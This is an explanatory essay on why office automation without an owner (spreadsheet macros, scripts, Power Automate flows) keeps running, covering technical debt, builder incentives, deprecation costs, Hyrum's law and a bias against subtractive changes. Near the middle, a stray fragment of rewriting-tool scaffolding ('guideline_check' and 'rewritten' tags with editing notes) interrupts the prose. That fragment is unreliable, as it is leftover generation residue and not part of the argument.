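# Why automation without an owner keeps running instead of being retired

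## What is unowned automation, and what does retiring it involve?

Unowned automation is automation that still runs although no one is responsible for it. Offices do much of their routine work with small pieces of automation, which often keep running after the people who built them change jobs. Some are spreadsheets with macros, which are recorded or written instructions that the spreadsheet program carries out by itself. Others are scripts, which are short programs that a computer starts on a schedule, or software robots, which operate existing programs through their screens as a clerk would (robotic process automation, or RPA).

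Retiring unowned automation means switching it off for good, moving its users elsewhere, and removing its code, data and access rights. Organizations often don't do this. One explanation is that the builder gets the benefit while the work of documenting, testing and removing the automation falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Another possibility is that people keep the automation because it still does something they need.

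### One macro, three teams and no analyst

Suppose a finance analyst receives two reports every month, one from the sales system and one from the accounting system, whose totals never quite agree. She writes a spreadsheet macro that matches the two line by line and lists the differences. Within a year, three other teams rely on the list, one to close the month's books, one to chase unpaid invoices and one to prepare a forecast. Then the analyst takes a job elsewhere. The file stays on the shared drive, a scheduled task opens it on the first working day of each month, and the list goes out as before.

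While she worked there, the macro had an owner, meaning a person or team answerable for it, with the authority and time to change it or switch it off. Her manager has that authority but may not know the macro exists. A colleague restarts it when it hangs, but nobody has asked him to answer for its results, and he could hardly stop it without the consent of three teams.

Software vendors use the word more narrowly. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*, a help page for Power Automate, defines an "orphaned flow" as an automated workflow with no valid owner account. Such a flow can fail if it uses connections tied to the departed person's account, and the page's remedy is for an administrator to add a new co-owner. That repairs the permissions, but the new co-owner may still not know what the flow does or have time to find out, so a company could fill every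 owner field in its records and still have plenty of unowned automation.

Spreadsheets often have no such field. In *Spreadsheet Hell*, Murphy (2008) drew on the experience of several developers who worked with large corporations. He reported that in general he could find no identifiable person or body responsible for managing spreadsheets. In many organizations, he wrote, the responsibility fell between the IT department and the business users.

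### How a personal tool becomes permanent

Nobody in the example decided that three teams should depend on the macro. Grossman (2008), in *Source Code Protection for Applications Written in Microsoft Excel and Google Spreadsheet*, uses the term "de facto spreadsheet application" for a spreadsheet that someone builds for personal use and that then reaches other people. He contrasts it with the intentional application, which a developer builds for others from the start, and with the "accidental legacy application", which a person inherits on starting a new job. The analyst's macro becomes a de facto application when the first team starts to use it. Grossman had copies of the file in mind, but reliance on the output has much the same effect. Without anyone changing it, the macro then becomes an accidental legacy application when her successor finds it in a folder. One inherited spreadsheet that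 Grossman mentions led to a loss of several million dollars.

*Metrics-Based Spreadsheet Visualization* (2008) defines legacy spreadsheets as those that are vital to the organization but no longer under development. It similarly observes that people do not deliberately turn a working spreadsheet into a legacy one.

Murphy's contributors supplied approximate timings for four recent projects, all still in use when he wrote. The last column is simple division.

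| Development time | Live so far | Development as a share of live time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14 months | 21% |
| 6 months | 4 years | 13% |
| 12 months | 9 years | 11% |
| 5 months | 7 years | 6% |

Every spreadsheet had been in use for more than four times as long as it took to develop, and that ratio would keep growing because they were all still running. Yet Murphy complained that most of the published guidance dealt with development.

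He also describes an automation whose builder was still at the company. A member of the consolidation team had recorded and patched together a macro that produced the monthly management reports for 120 business units. It ran for eight hours overnight and failed most months, and each failure delayed all financial reporting by at least a day, often by two or three. The builder guarded the macro closely and did not welcome help. If the builder had resigned, the macro would have had no owner, and the business units would still have needed its reports.

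text's absence of one, so none remain.
- Figures of speech: "die young" is now "don't last long".
- Ending: The two closing sentences are merged into one plain conclusion.
- Personification: A paper "reproduces estimates", which is standard usage and which the human allowed.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
These stories come from consultants, who see the spreadsheets that survive. Other figures suggest that most personal tools don't last long. In the survey behind *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (2008), only 15.7% of respondents reported creating spreadsheets that often became "permanent assets" for their organization. The share was 47.4% in the more experienced group and 2.3% in the other, and the experienced users also built for larger audiences. *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* (Franco, Santos and colleagues,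 2016) reproduces estimates that, among software in use in 2005, programs end users had made for themselves were two years old on average, while management information systems were twenty. The analyst's macro therefore probably belongs to a minority that a competent person built well enough for others to want.

### The work of retirement

Suppose somebody does decide to end it. The work falls into five steps.

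1. Find the users. The distribution list shows three teams, but not the people to whom they forward the file, nor another workbook that reads figures out of it.
2. Learn what the macro does, including the exceptions. If the code skips every invoice from one subsidiary, there was presumably a reason, and the analyst may have been the only person who knew it.
3. Replace it or drop it. If the teams still need the differences, something else has to produce them.
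4. Switch it off, and wait long enough to hear from anyone whom the first step missed. A person who opens the list only at year-end will not complain in March.
5. Remove the code, the data and the access: the scheduled task, the stored password, the old copies.

Deprecation is a managed process for retiring a system, in which an organization announces the end and moves users off the system before removing it.

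The last step takes more work than it seems to. *Retire an application*, a checklist for the developers of GOV.UK, the British government's website, has twelve items to complete for a single application once someone has decided to retire it. Nearly all are clean-up. Developers delete the application's tests, mark it as retired in the sign-on system, have its public web addresses withdrawn, drop its database, unpublish its pages, remove it from error monitoring and several sets of configuration files, correct the architecture diagram and archive the code.

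DfE's *Data Decommissioning* (2025), a standard of Britain's Department for Education, covers the earlier part. It requires staff to define what will go, understand all the users and tell them why and when, write a plan, get approval from a board or a senior official, check that linked systems still work, end contracts and licences, and keep an audit trail. The department assigns these duties to "Information Asset and System Owners". The analyst's macro has no owner, so someone must volunteer to become one and take on all these duties before the standard can be followed.

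Switching automation off is only one part of retiring it. According to Microsoft's *Power Automate licensing FAQ*, when a flow's owner has left and nobody acts, the service slows the flow down, notifies any remaining owners and turns the flow off after 14 days. This is a check that a macro on a shared drive doesn't have, but it covers only the fourth step of retirement. The users may first learn of the change when the list does not arrive.

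### Technical debt, and who pays it

Programmers commonly call the burden that the analyst leaves behind technical debt, meaning future work created by a shortcut taken now. Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a conference report on financial software that his small team was writing. He wrote that shipping first-time code is like going into debt, and that a little debt speeds development if the team promptly pays it back with a rewrite. Until then, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt." He warned that debt left unpaid could bring an entire engineering organization to a standstill.

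Cunningham did not use the word "principal", but later writers completed the analogy. The principal is the cost of fixing the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work until someone fixes it. Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives a worked example. A confusing program structure turns a four-day change into a six-day one, so the interest is two days per change. Cleaning up the structure would take five days, which is the principal. For one change the clean-up is a bad bargain, at 5 + 4 = 9 days against 6. For three changes it wins, at 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 days against 3 × 6 = 18. In general the clean-up pays if

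number of future changes × interest per change > principal.

Fowler is sceptical that anyone can fill in these numbers with much accuracy, since programmers' productivity resists objective measurement.

The analyst's shortcut might have been to type the column names of both reports into her macro, which saved her an afternoon. Whenever someone renames a column in the sales system, the macro stops until somebody finds the old name in the code and corrects it. Her code could be tidy and still fall into debt. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham objected to the idea that he had been excusing poor code. He used "debt" to mean the gap between a program and what its team has since come to understand about the problem. A macro that fitted the business in its first year develops that gap as the business changes.

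The debt metaphor leaves out the possibility that one person borrows and another repays. With an ordinary loan, the person who takes the money owes it. This was roughly true of Cunningham's team, because every member kept at least a general knowledge of the whole program, and those who hurried would later have to deal with the result. Allman's *Managing Technical Debt* (2012) calls this difference from financial debt "perhaps the most pernicious one", because whoever takes on technical debt can usually leave others to repay it, which encourages more borrowing. Developers often do not maintain their own code, and may have changed projects or employers before the worst problems appear. Sometimes the users bear the consequences. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the macro exactly. The analyst saved an afternoon, and her successor or the three teams will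 lose later ones. Fowler's inequality still holds for the organization as a whole, but no one person bears both sides of it.

The people affected by technical debt may not recognize it. Wiese (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*, observes that business managers see the time pressure that causes the debt and the missed deadlines and failures that result from it, but not the debt itself.

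Retiring a system cancels its technical debt without anyone having to do the deferred work. Allman credits the software engineer Steve McConnell with the point that taking on debt therefore becomes more attractive near the end of a system's life. Deferring work can still go wrong. The University of California, Berkeley, declined to spend a million dollars upgrading its CalMail email system because it planned to replace the system within 12 months. In November 2011 two disks failed in quick succession during a period of very heavy use, and CalMail went down. The chief information officer, Shelton Waggener, said afterwards that he had made the decision himself and that the storage upgrade would have been a good investment. Unlike CalMail, the macro has no owner or end date, so nobody can work out how long its debt will run.

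### Useful, harmless or costly

Every month, a file arrives and nobody edits the macro's code. This looks the same from outside whichever of three conditions the macro is in.

The macro may be old but still useful, with teams acting on its list and no other system producing it. *Regulation and the Integrity of Spreadsheets in the Information Supply Chain* (2008) argues that spreadsheets persist largely because they meet changing business needs while central systems take at least six months to catch up. Some organizations tried to ban spreadsheets from critical work, but staff used them anyway. A macro like this needs an owner and perhaps repair, and it becomes a candidate for retirement only once something else does its job.

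It may be obsolete but harmless. Suppose the company has bought an accounting system that does the matching itself, and the three teams now delete the list unread. The old automation uses a little storage and irritates them for a few seconds. Such automation may be very common. *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019), a small survey at one university, found that few staff archived their spreadsheets regularly, and concluded that the vast majority of spreadsheets on the institution's servers were probably redundant. It inferred this from what staff reported, so it is weak evidence about the files themselves.

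Or the macro may be obsolete and still create security risks or extra work. The teams delete the list, but each month the macro logs in to the ledger with a stored password that nobody has changed since the analyst left. *Retiring service components securely*, British government guidance, warns that legacy and dormant systems can pose significant security risks. At one client of a contributor to *Spreadsheet Hell*, a quarterly change of report headings took about 15 developer days in one model and one day in another. Spending 60 days a year may be justified for a report that people use but is a waste for one that nobody opens, and the code would look the same in both cases.

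Only obsolete automation is a candidate for retirement, and where it is harmless, the five steps may take more effort than they save. Age alone is not a reason to retire it. Fowler points out that technical debt creates extra work when someone has to change the code, not as time passes, so ugly but stable code can stay as it is. Wiese likewise sees no problem in debt-ridden code that nobody will modify again. A nine-year-old spreadsheet could be in any of the three conditions, and it is an owner's job to find out which by asking the users and looking inside.

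### The same macro with an AI agent to repair it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can carry out a task in several steps, such as reading files, editing code and running it. An AI-maintained workflow is a recurring process whose code or instructions are repaired and changed mainly by such agents. Suppose the company gives an agent access to the shared drive. When the sales system's administrators rename a column and the macro fails, the agent reads the error message, corrects the name, runs the macro again and sends out the list, without the three teams noticing anything.

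The agent now repairs the macro but does not own it, because the company cannot hold the agent accountable for the figures and has not given it authority to end the process. A successful repair also does not show that any person still understands the macro. A team's loss of that shared understanding is called cognitive debt. The agent can lose its owner too. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced tools for reviewing, blocking or deleting AI agents whose creators had left the organization. If the person who set up the repair agent also resigns, both the agent and the macro are unowned, and the agent keeps the macro running.

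## Why does the builder gain while others pay for upkeep?

The person who builds a macro usually decides how carefully to build it. She compares the hours it will take her to build with the hours it will save her. Her employer also has to consider the other people who will use and repair the macro, some of them after she has left. Much of the upkeep is therefore an externality, and so is any time the macro saves other people.

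### Two accounts for one macro

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the finance analyst takes 20 hours to build her macro, which saves her 4 hours of matching each month. She uses it for 12 months before she leaves, so she saves 48 hours and ends 28 hours ahead. Over the macro's whole life, its list also saves the three other teams a total of 200 hours.

She could document the macro and write tests that check whether it still gives the right answers after a change. This would take her another 30 hours and save the people who maintain it later 80 hours of figuring it out and fixing it.

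| Hours | Macro alone | With documentation and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's work | −20 | −50 |
| Analyst's saving before she leaves | +48 | +48 |
| Analyst's balance | +28 | −2 |
| Other teams' saving | +200 | +200 |
| Avoidable upkeep by others | −80 | 0 |
| Organization's balance | +148 | +198 |

The organization forgoes a net 50 hours if she skips the documentation and tests. But adding them would leave her 2 hours worse off than if she had kept matching the reports by hand, so she could skip them without being lazy or careless.

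Let c be the hours that documentation and tests take, S the hours of later upkeep they save, and f the share of that upkeep the builder would otherwise have done herself. The work saves the organization time if S > c, but it saves the builder time only if f × S > c. With the figures above, f has to exceed 37.5%. For an analyst who is about to leave, f is zero. One who expected to do half the upkeep would save herself 40 hours by spending 30, so she would have a selfish reason to document.

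So the argument mainly concerns builders who leave or hand their work over. It also assumes that the macro keeps running after they go. If the finance department retired it on the analyst's last day, nobody would need the documentation and the 30 hours would be wasted. Retiring it later will also take time, and someone other than the analyst will have to spend it.

### When the extra work falls on other people

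Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, described a similar split in software for groups, or computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW). His simplest example is automatic meeting scheduling. The person calling the meeting lists who should attend, and the program searches everyone's electronic calendar for a free hour. That person, usually a manager, benefits. But the feature works only if the subordinates keep electronic calendars, which most would not otherwise do. If they don't, the program treats all their hours as free and books meetings that clash with their other commitments.

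Grudin thought managers approved such features because they could easily imagine the benefit to people like themselves and overlooked the work required of everyone else. A finance manager could make the same mistake with the macro. She sees that the monthly matching now takes no time, but other people will have to do the upkeep later.

In Grudin's cases, though, the people who had to do the extra work were already there and could refuse, so the software failed. In one company, an employee who reported a priority problem began to receive automatic requests for progress reports, which would be forwarded to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. When the system flagged their inactivity, they wrote small programs that changed the dates on their files so that they appeared to be using it, and the company eventually withdrew the system.

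The people who will maintain the analyst's macro have no such chance to object. Her successor may not work at the company when she builds it, and by the time he discovers the upkeep, three teams depend on the list. The split between who does the work and who benefits, which made the group software Grudin studied fail, may therefore help local automation survive. This extends his argument, since he did not study macros or scripts.

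Grudin also observed that a company will often change people's jobs to make an expensive new system succeed, for example by creating the post of database administrator, but won't do this for every small application. This helps explain why a central accounting system has staff assigned to it while a macro in the same department has none.

Making the extra work part of somebody's job can solve the problem. Grudin's example was documentation. He suggested that programmers in the late 1960s might have been unhappy if their employers had forced them to document code for the company's benefit. By 1988, more programmers had come to see it as part of their work, and employers included it in job descriptions. The analyst's job description, however, covers finance and doesn't include documenting code.

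*A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir, 2008) describes a 2001 audit of 78 worksheets belonging to the accounting staff of an international company, carried out by a student working alongside them. The researchers thought spreadsheet users neglected documentation and thorough testing because they had little IT training and saw no direct connection between those tasks and a spreadsheet's success. They did not measure this explanation, but it is consistent with the analyst's incentives, since to her the macro succeeds when the list comes out right each month.

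### Why prevention earns no credit

Even an analyst who meant to stay might get little thanks for spending 30 hours on documentation. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company, and draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals and cars.

In Repenning and Sterman's model, a process's output depends on how many hours people work and how much they can produce per hour, which the model calls capability. Staff can spend an hour producing things or improving their capability. Under pressure, they cut back on maintenance, training and documentation, and output rises at once because they have more time to produce. Capability declines only later. Staff then need more hours to reach the same target, which leaves even less time for improvement.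 Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

One of their cases closely resembles the macro. A product development organization wanted to build a library of designs and software that its engineers could reuse. An engineering manager explained that an engineer might skip documenting her steps for the library, which let her finish her own project more efficiently. In the long run, though, this kept the organization from reusing its work.

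Managers may not see this happening, because output figures don't show that documentation was skipped. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a team that needs six more productive hours per person each week. The manager applies pressure, and the staff find two of those hours by cutting breaks and other idle time and the other four by doing less training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that people had been slacking, but the real increase in effort is only a third of that.

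Companies also promoted people who rescued troubled projects. One project leader told the researchers that this was how he had got where he was. In the analyst's company, a colleague who revives the macro the night before the books close will probably get thanks from three teams. If her tests had caught the fault a week earlier, nobody would have had a reason to thank her.

Repenning and Sterman report some evidence that prevention saves money once a company commits to it. The chemicals company Du Pont spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry leaders did, yet its equipment was available less of the time. Its staff built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a training game. At plants that had adopted the resulting programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants they rose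 by an average of 7%. The early adopters may have differed from the other plants in ways that affected costs, so the programme may not account for the whole difference.

At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a team stopped the wasteful burning-off of butane in two weeks for $5,000, saving $1.5 million a year. Some of them had known about the waste and how to stop it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief that there was no time for improvement. A second reason, according to the incentive argument, is that the savings went to the refinery and not to the people who would have done the work.

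### A formal model of the same problem

*The Data Hydration Gap* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper, gives a mathematical version of the argument. It concerns companies where each business unit maintains its own data and publishes it for other units, an arrangement called a data mesh. Each of N units chooses the quality, q, and generality, g, of its data, both from 0 to 1. Generality is how easily other units can reuse the data, and covers things like documentation, standard formats and stable interfaces.

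A unit bears the whole cost of making its data general, which is

κg + ½γg²q,

where κ and γ set how expensive the work is. In return the unit gets a benefit of αβqg. Here α is the value the unit places on its own analysis, and β measures how much generality improves the data for the unit itself, perhaps because the work of standardizing exposes errors. Every other unit gets a benefit of λqg, where λ is the value of using another unit's data.

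Each unit keeps adding generality until a little more would cost it as much as it gains. That happens at

g = (αβ − κ/q) / γ,

or at zero if this number is negative. A planner acting for the whole company would also count the benefit to the other N − 1 units and would choose a g that is higher by (N − 1)λ/γ. That expression holds only while both answers lie between 0 and 1, and it leaves out users who don't belong to any of the N units.

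The value of the data to others, λ, does not affect how much generality the unit provides. If other units come to need the data twice as much, the planner wants more generality, but the unit provides the same amount as before. If αβ is smaller than κ/q, the unit provides none. The analyst in the worked example is in that position. Documentation would not help her own use of the macro, so she writes none, however many teams depend on it.

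Besanson then considers units that later need each other's data and find it unusable. Each unit has to build its own connection to every other unit, and Besanson counts that work as technical debt. If no unit has invested in generality and all units are alike, the debt is proportional to N(N − 1), where N is the number of units. Five units have 20 possible connections and twenty have 380, so a company with four times as many units has 19 times as much debt.

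This rapid growth depends on every unit both supplying and using data. The macro has one supplier and three users, so a fourth user would add only one more dependency. An office where every team builds macros that use the output of every other team's macros would be closer to Besanson's case.

The model also assumes that every unit knows all the costs and benefits, that the units are identical, and that they all choose at the same time and only once. In a real company, units that expect to deal with each other for years could agree to document their data for one another. A departing analyst has nothing to gain from such an agreement, so the assumption of a single choice may fit her better than a permanent business unit. Besanson has no data from real companies and presents the growth of debt as a prediction for others to test.

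### What spreadsheet builders report doing

*Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* suggests that people who build for the largest audiences take more care, although we might expect them to take the least if builders neglect work that mainly benefits others. It compares the most and least experienced groups from a survey of 1,597 respondents. The 175 people in the most experienced group rated their own expertise as high, called spreadsheets critical to their jobs and normally built models of more than 10,000 cells. The 165 in the least experienced group met none of those conditions.

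| | Least experienced | Most experienced | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for more than five other people | 6.3% | 28.9% | 17.7% |
| Always divide spreadsheets into modules | 2.3% | 51.8% | 20.4% |
| Always test | 8.0% | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Never test | 40.6% | 1.8% | 17.1% |

The experienced group's spreadsheets also lasted longer. In that group, 70.4% said the models they used lasted more than a year on average, while 56.2% of the least experienced group said theirs lasted less than a year. Like the survey's figures on "permanent assets", these results suggest that long-lived spreadsheets come disproportionately from skilled people, who do at least some of the work that they would skip according to the incentive argument.

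But testing also helps the builder. Someone whose job depends on a very large spreadsheet will suffer if it gives a wrong answer while she is using it, so her f in the worked example's terms is high. Documentation for a successor tests the argument better, because the builder may get nothing from it, but the comparison gives no figures on documentation. It does report that 68.3% of the most experienced group and 81.1% of all respondents normally worked alone. When such a person leaves, there may be no colleague who knows how the spreadsheet works. The respondents were mostly business-school graduates and people on the mailing lists of two software firms, and they were describing their own habits, so ordinary offices may well test less than these respondents reported.

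The audit by Clermont and colleagues shows a smaller way of leaving work to others. When spreadsheet users saw a wrong number, they often typed the right one over the formula because finding the fault seemed to take too long. This corrected that month's report, but the cell no longer responded to changes elsewhere in the spreadsheet, so a later report could be wrong without any warning. Anyone who had taken over by then would have to find the cell without knowing how the author had meant the spreadsheet to work.

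### Shortcuts that are worth taking

Skipping documentation can be the right choice for the organization as well as for the builder. Documentation saves the 80 hours in the example only if the macro lasts long enough for other people to maintain it, and many macros don't. If one in five does, documenting all five would take 150 hours and save 80. With these invented figures, requiring documentation for every macro from the start saves time overall only if more than three in eight last that long.

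It would make more sense to document the macro only once a second team relies on it, but by then the analyst already benefits from it and gains nothing from the extra work. She may not even know that a colleague has forwarded the list.

Franco and colleagues accept that deliberate technical debt can be beneficial, provided its costs stay visible and under control. But in their simulation of software maintenance, a team that let debt accumulate by concentrating too heavily on new features could end up with higher costs and fewer features than one that did regular preventive work. With a macro, the analyst who wrote it may be the only person who knows that she typed the column names into the code, so when she leaves, nobody still there knows about the shortcut.

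### Builders who pay for their own shortcuts

Many builders suffer the consequences of their own shortcuts. Repenning and Sterman mention a software engineer who skips documentation to finish on time and feels the full effect weeks or months later, when she has to fix bugs in her own code. In Murphy's account, the builder of a macro that failed most months was still there and had to live with the failures. An externality can't fully explain such cases. A deadline this week counts for more than a repair next month, even when the same person faces both.

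Evidence from professional programmers suggests that dealing with the extra work from a shortcut prompts people to fix it. *Beyond the Code* (Xavier, Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) studied 286 problems in five open-source projects that the developers had themselves labelled as technical debt and later resolved. The researchers asked developers involved in the repairs for their reasons and received 30 answers. Developers took on the debt to ship earlier in 45% of cases. The most common reason for fixing it, at 66%, was to reduce the "interest", the extra work it kept causing.

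The developers closed these issues after a median of 16.7 days, compared with 4.0 days for all issues, although the code changes were about the same size. Xavier and colleagues looked only at debt that somebody had repaid, so their figures can't show how much is never repaid. Still, people who keep working on a program have a reason to clean it up once the extra work becomes annoying enough. The analyst loses that reason when she leaves. Her successor will find the extra work annoying too, but he has to work out what the macro does before he can improve it.

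Deadline pressure may be enough to explain why the builder took the shortcut, so the incentive argument is more useful for explaining why nobody fixes it after the builder has moved on.

### Automation that would never have existed

The most awkward problem for the argument is that a builder who had to do all the later work might build nothing. In the worked example, a strict rule requiring documentation and tests would leave the analyst 2 hours worse off than if she had never started, so she would go back to matching the reports by hand. The organization would lose the 148 hours it gains even from the undocumented macro, in an attempt to gain another 50. Many useful macros exist because one person could make them quickly without asking for a budget.

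Counting only the upkeep that builders leave to others is therefore misleading. The other teams' 200 hours are also an externality, but a beneficial one. The analyst gets neither credit for those hours nor blame for the 80 hours of upkeep. If an organization charged her for the upkeep without rewarding her for the benefit, it would have less unowned automation, but also less automation that people wanted.

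The three teams gain the most from documentation and tests, but each may still have a reason to wait for another team to do the work. Suppose the 80 hours of avoidable upkeep fall on them equally, at just under 27 hours each. If someone spent 30 hours on documentation and tests, the teams would save a net 50 hours between them. But a team that did all the work alone would spend 30 hours to save itself just under 27.

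## Why does nobody switch it off after the builder leaves?

Suppose that, three years after the analyst leaves, the company buys an accounting system that matches the two reports by itself. The macro is now obsolete, but it still runs every month and people still spend time on it. Whether the analyst should have documented it no longer matters, because nobody can recover the hours she spent building it or the hours others spent repairing it. The company now has to decide whether retiring the macro would take less work than it would save.

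### The cost of keeping it and the cost of retiring it

The figures in this example are again invented. The analyst's old finance team and the three teams that receive the list each lose about half an hour a month restarting the macro or working out why its list disagrees with the new system. That makes 6 hours a year per team and 24 hours across the four.

The five steps of retirement would take one team 60 hours. There is also a 5% chance that somebody still depends on the list in a way nobody has noticed, and that losing it would cause 400 hours of disruption. This risk adds 20 hours on average, so the expected total is 80 hours.

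| | Whole organization | Team that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of retirement | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Saving per year | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Time to break even | 40 months | 13 years 4 months |

More generally, the number of years to break even is

(r + p × d) / s,

where r is the hours that retirement takes, p the chance of a disruption, d the hours it would cost and s the hours saved each year. The organization and the team have different values of s.

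The table assumes that the team that switches off the macro also handles any disruption. Even if other people handled all of it, the team would need 60 / 6 = 10 years to break even. A manager who expects to change jobs in three or four years has no reason to start retiring the macro.

If the four teams split the work and the risk equally, each would break even in 40 months, just as the organization would. But somebody would first have to notice that all four were losing time to the same macro, add up the hours and persuade the teams to contribute, and the macro has no owner whose job it is to do this.

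### Costs that nobody adds up

Engineers at Google describe the same difficulty in a book chapter on deprecation, drawing on their experience retiring large internal systems. They write that a team to remove obsolete systems costs real money, while the costs of letting a system run unattended "are not readily observable". In the example, the 60 hours would appear in one team's work plan. The 24 hours are short interruptions spread across four teams, and probably nobody records them.

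Other burdens of keeping an old system are even harder to measure. Google's engineers found that when an old and a new system do the same job, people may have to write code that converts data between them, and the two systems can come to depend on each other. Developers also have to keep the new system compatible with the old one, which slows its improvement. The finance team might keep outdated column names in the new accounting system only because the macro looks for them. The 24 hours don't include any of this. The engineers add that the burdens of removing a system are often just as spread out, so even a careful estimate of either side could be wrong.

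Delay can also make retirement harder. At Google, labelling a system as obsolete without setting a deadline slightly reduced new uses of it, but rarely led teams to stop using it. A system that many programs already used also tended to attract a large share of new uses. In an office, a new employee might copy a colleague's workbook, including the formulas that read the macro's list, becoming another user to find.

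Google's engineers believe that every organization of reasonable size has projects that people still use but nobody clearly owns or maintains. Sometimes the owners have moved to a successor project and left the old one running, hoping it will fade away, even though a critical project still depends on it. The engineers found that such projects were unlikely to disappear unless removing them was someone's main job. When removal was a side project, it almost always lost out to other work.

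Those owners had only changed projects, so automation can lose its owner while the builder still works at the same company. The chapter describes one company's experience and doesn't count how many removals stalled. But Google was well equipped for removals, because its engineers could search a shared store of code to find which programs used an old component. Even so, some teams didn't know they depended on one. A finance department with files on a shared drive would probably find removal harder.

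### Hyrum's law

The 5% chance of disruption comes from users nobody knows about. Google's engineers explain Hyrum's law in another chapter of the same book. Once an interface between programs has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its makers have promised.

Their example is a common way of storing a set of items. A program that stores five fruit names this way may get them back in a different order. Most programmers know not to rely on the order, but some write programs that do, often without realizing it, and those programs break when somebody improves the storage method. The designers of some programming languages therefore scramble the order deliberately. Other programmers then used the scrambled order as a crude source of random numbers, so removing the scrambling would now break their programs.

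The macro's users could depend on it in similar ways. The forecasting team's workbook might read a total from row 40 of the list. A clerk who never opens the list might treat its arrival as the signal that the month's sales data are complete. The new accounting system could match every invoice correctly and still not help either of them. Google's engineers say that a new system rarely matches the old one exactly, so somebody has to examine each use separately.

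The risk grows with the number of users. If each of n users has an independent 1% chance of relying on something nobody knows about, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 4.9% for five users, close to the figure in the example, and 39.5% for 50. With 50 users, retirement would take an expected 218 hours of work, and the organization would need about nine years to recover that time if upkeep stayed at 24 hours a year. An obsolete macro is therefore harder to retire if many people found it useful than if it never caught on.

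### Who gets the blame

The expected 20 hours of disruption is an average of two very different outcomes. In 19 cases out of 20, nothing goes wrong and hardly anyone notices. Google's engineers observe that when a team retires a system properly, the final shutdown is often the step outsiders notice least, because by then the system has no users. In the remaining case, several colleagues are angry and know who switched off the list.

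If the finance team leaves the macro running and it sends out a wrong figure, the blame is more likely to fall on the analyst, who has left. A cautious manager might therefore prefer a larger loss that nobody connects with her to a smaller one she would be blamed for. Suppose she would work an extra 1,000 hours to avoid being blamed for a disruption. A 5% chance of that blame then counts as 50 hours against switching the macro off, which raises her team's break-even time from 13 years to more than 21. The 1,000 hours are a guess, but any figure above zero gives her more reason to leave the macro running, and her caution saves the organization nothing.

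The builder's departure also removes one obstacle to switching the automation off. Google's engineers sometimes met resistance from colleagues who were fond of their own code. Google's *Simplicity*, a chapter from a separate book on keeping large services reliable, reports that engineers argued over large deletions, asking what would happen if they needed the code later. The analyst is no longer there to defend her macro, but she is also not there to tell the finance team which parts of it still matter, so the 60 hours may be an underestimate.

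### When it makes sense to wait

*Simplicity* answers the engineers' worry by pointing out that programmers can easily restore deleted code because they normally keep it in a system that records every version. The finance team could similarly keep a copy of the file and a note of its settings. If this cut a disruption from 400 hours to 40, the expected time spent on retirement would fall from 80 hours to 62. The organization would break even in 31 months and the team in just over 10 years.

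But a copy of the file doesn't help someone who has already missed a deadline. When a mistake is hard to undo, it can be worth waiting to learn more before acting. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value". Suppose it is June, and the finance team suspects that someone uses the list only for the annual accounts. Waiting until January requires 12 hours of upkeep. If the team then knows for certain whether anyone needs the list, the wait is worthwhile because it avoids an expected 20 hours of disruption.

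Waiting works only if somebody checks in December who used the list. If nobody does, the team knows no more the following June than it did before, and waiting another six months looks just as reasonable. The organization can spend 24 hours a year this way for years without ever collecting the information it was waiting for.

### Does anyone think of removing it?

People may also keep the macro because it never occurs to them to retire it. When it fails, a colleague is likely to ask how to get it working again, not whether anyone still needs it. Psychologists have some evidence that this kind of tendency is general. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz, *Nature*, 2021) reported a series of experiments in which people could solve a problem by adding or removing something.

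In the best-known experiment, participants had to steady a Lego roof that rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar. They could add more supports, or remove the block and let the roof rest directly on the pillar. The researchers told 98 participants that each piece they added would cost 10 cents, and only 40 of them (41%) removed the block, according to Science News Explores' *Most people will add something*. They told another 99 the same thing and added that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them (61%) removed the block.

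The extra sentence gave participants no new information. In an interview for the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, the researchers said that both groups, when asked, had known that removal was free. They concluded that many people in the first group had failed to think of removing the block, rather than rejecting the idea. In other experiments, people removed things more often after practice and less often when they also had to deal with unrelated information.

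In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) doubted that the instructions were neutral, because the first group's mentioned adding pieces but not removing them. A Lego figure in front of the tower may also have drawn attention away from the block at the back. They accepted that many different tasks had given results in the same direction, and that their criticism of the materials couldn't explain why distraction made people subtract less.

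Later results are mixed. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated the Lego task and a pattern-completion task with 55 Swedish and American adults. On patterns that didn't favour either approach, the adults were no more likely to add than to subtract. In the Lego task, a bias towards adding appeared only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added them. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, used larger samples of 588 and 751 people and found a preference for adding, which was weaker when subtraction was the more efficient solution.

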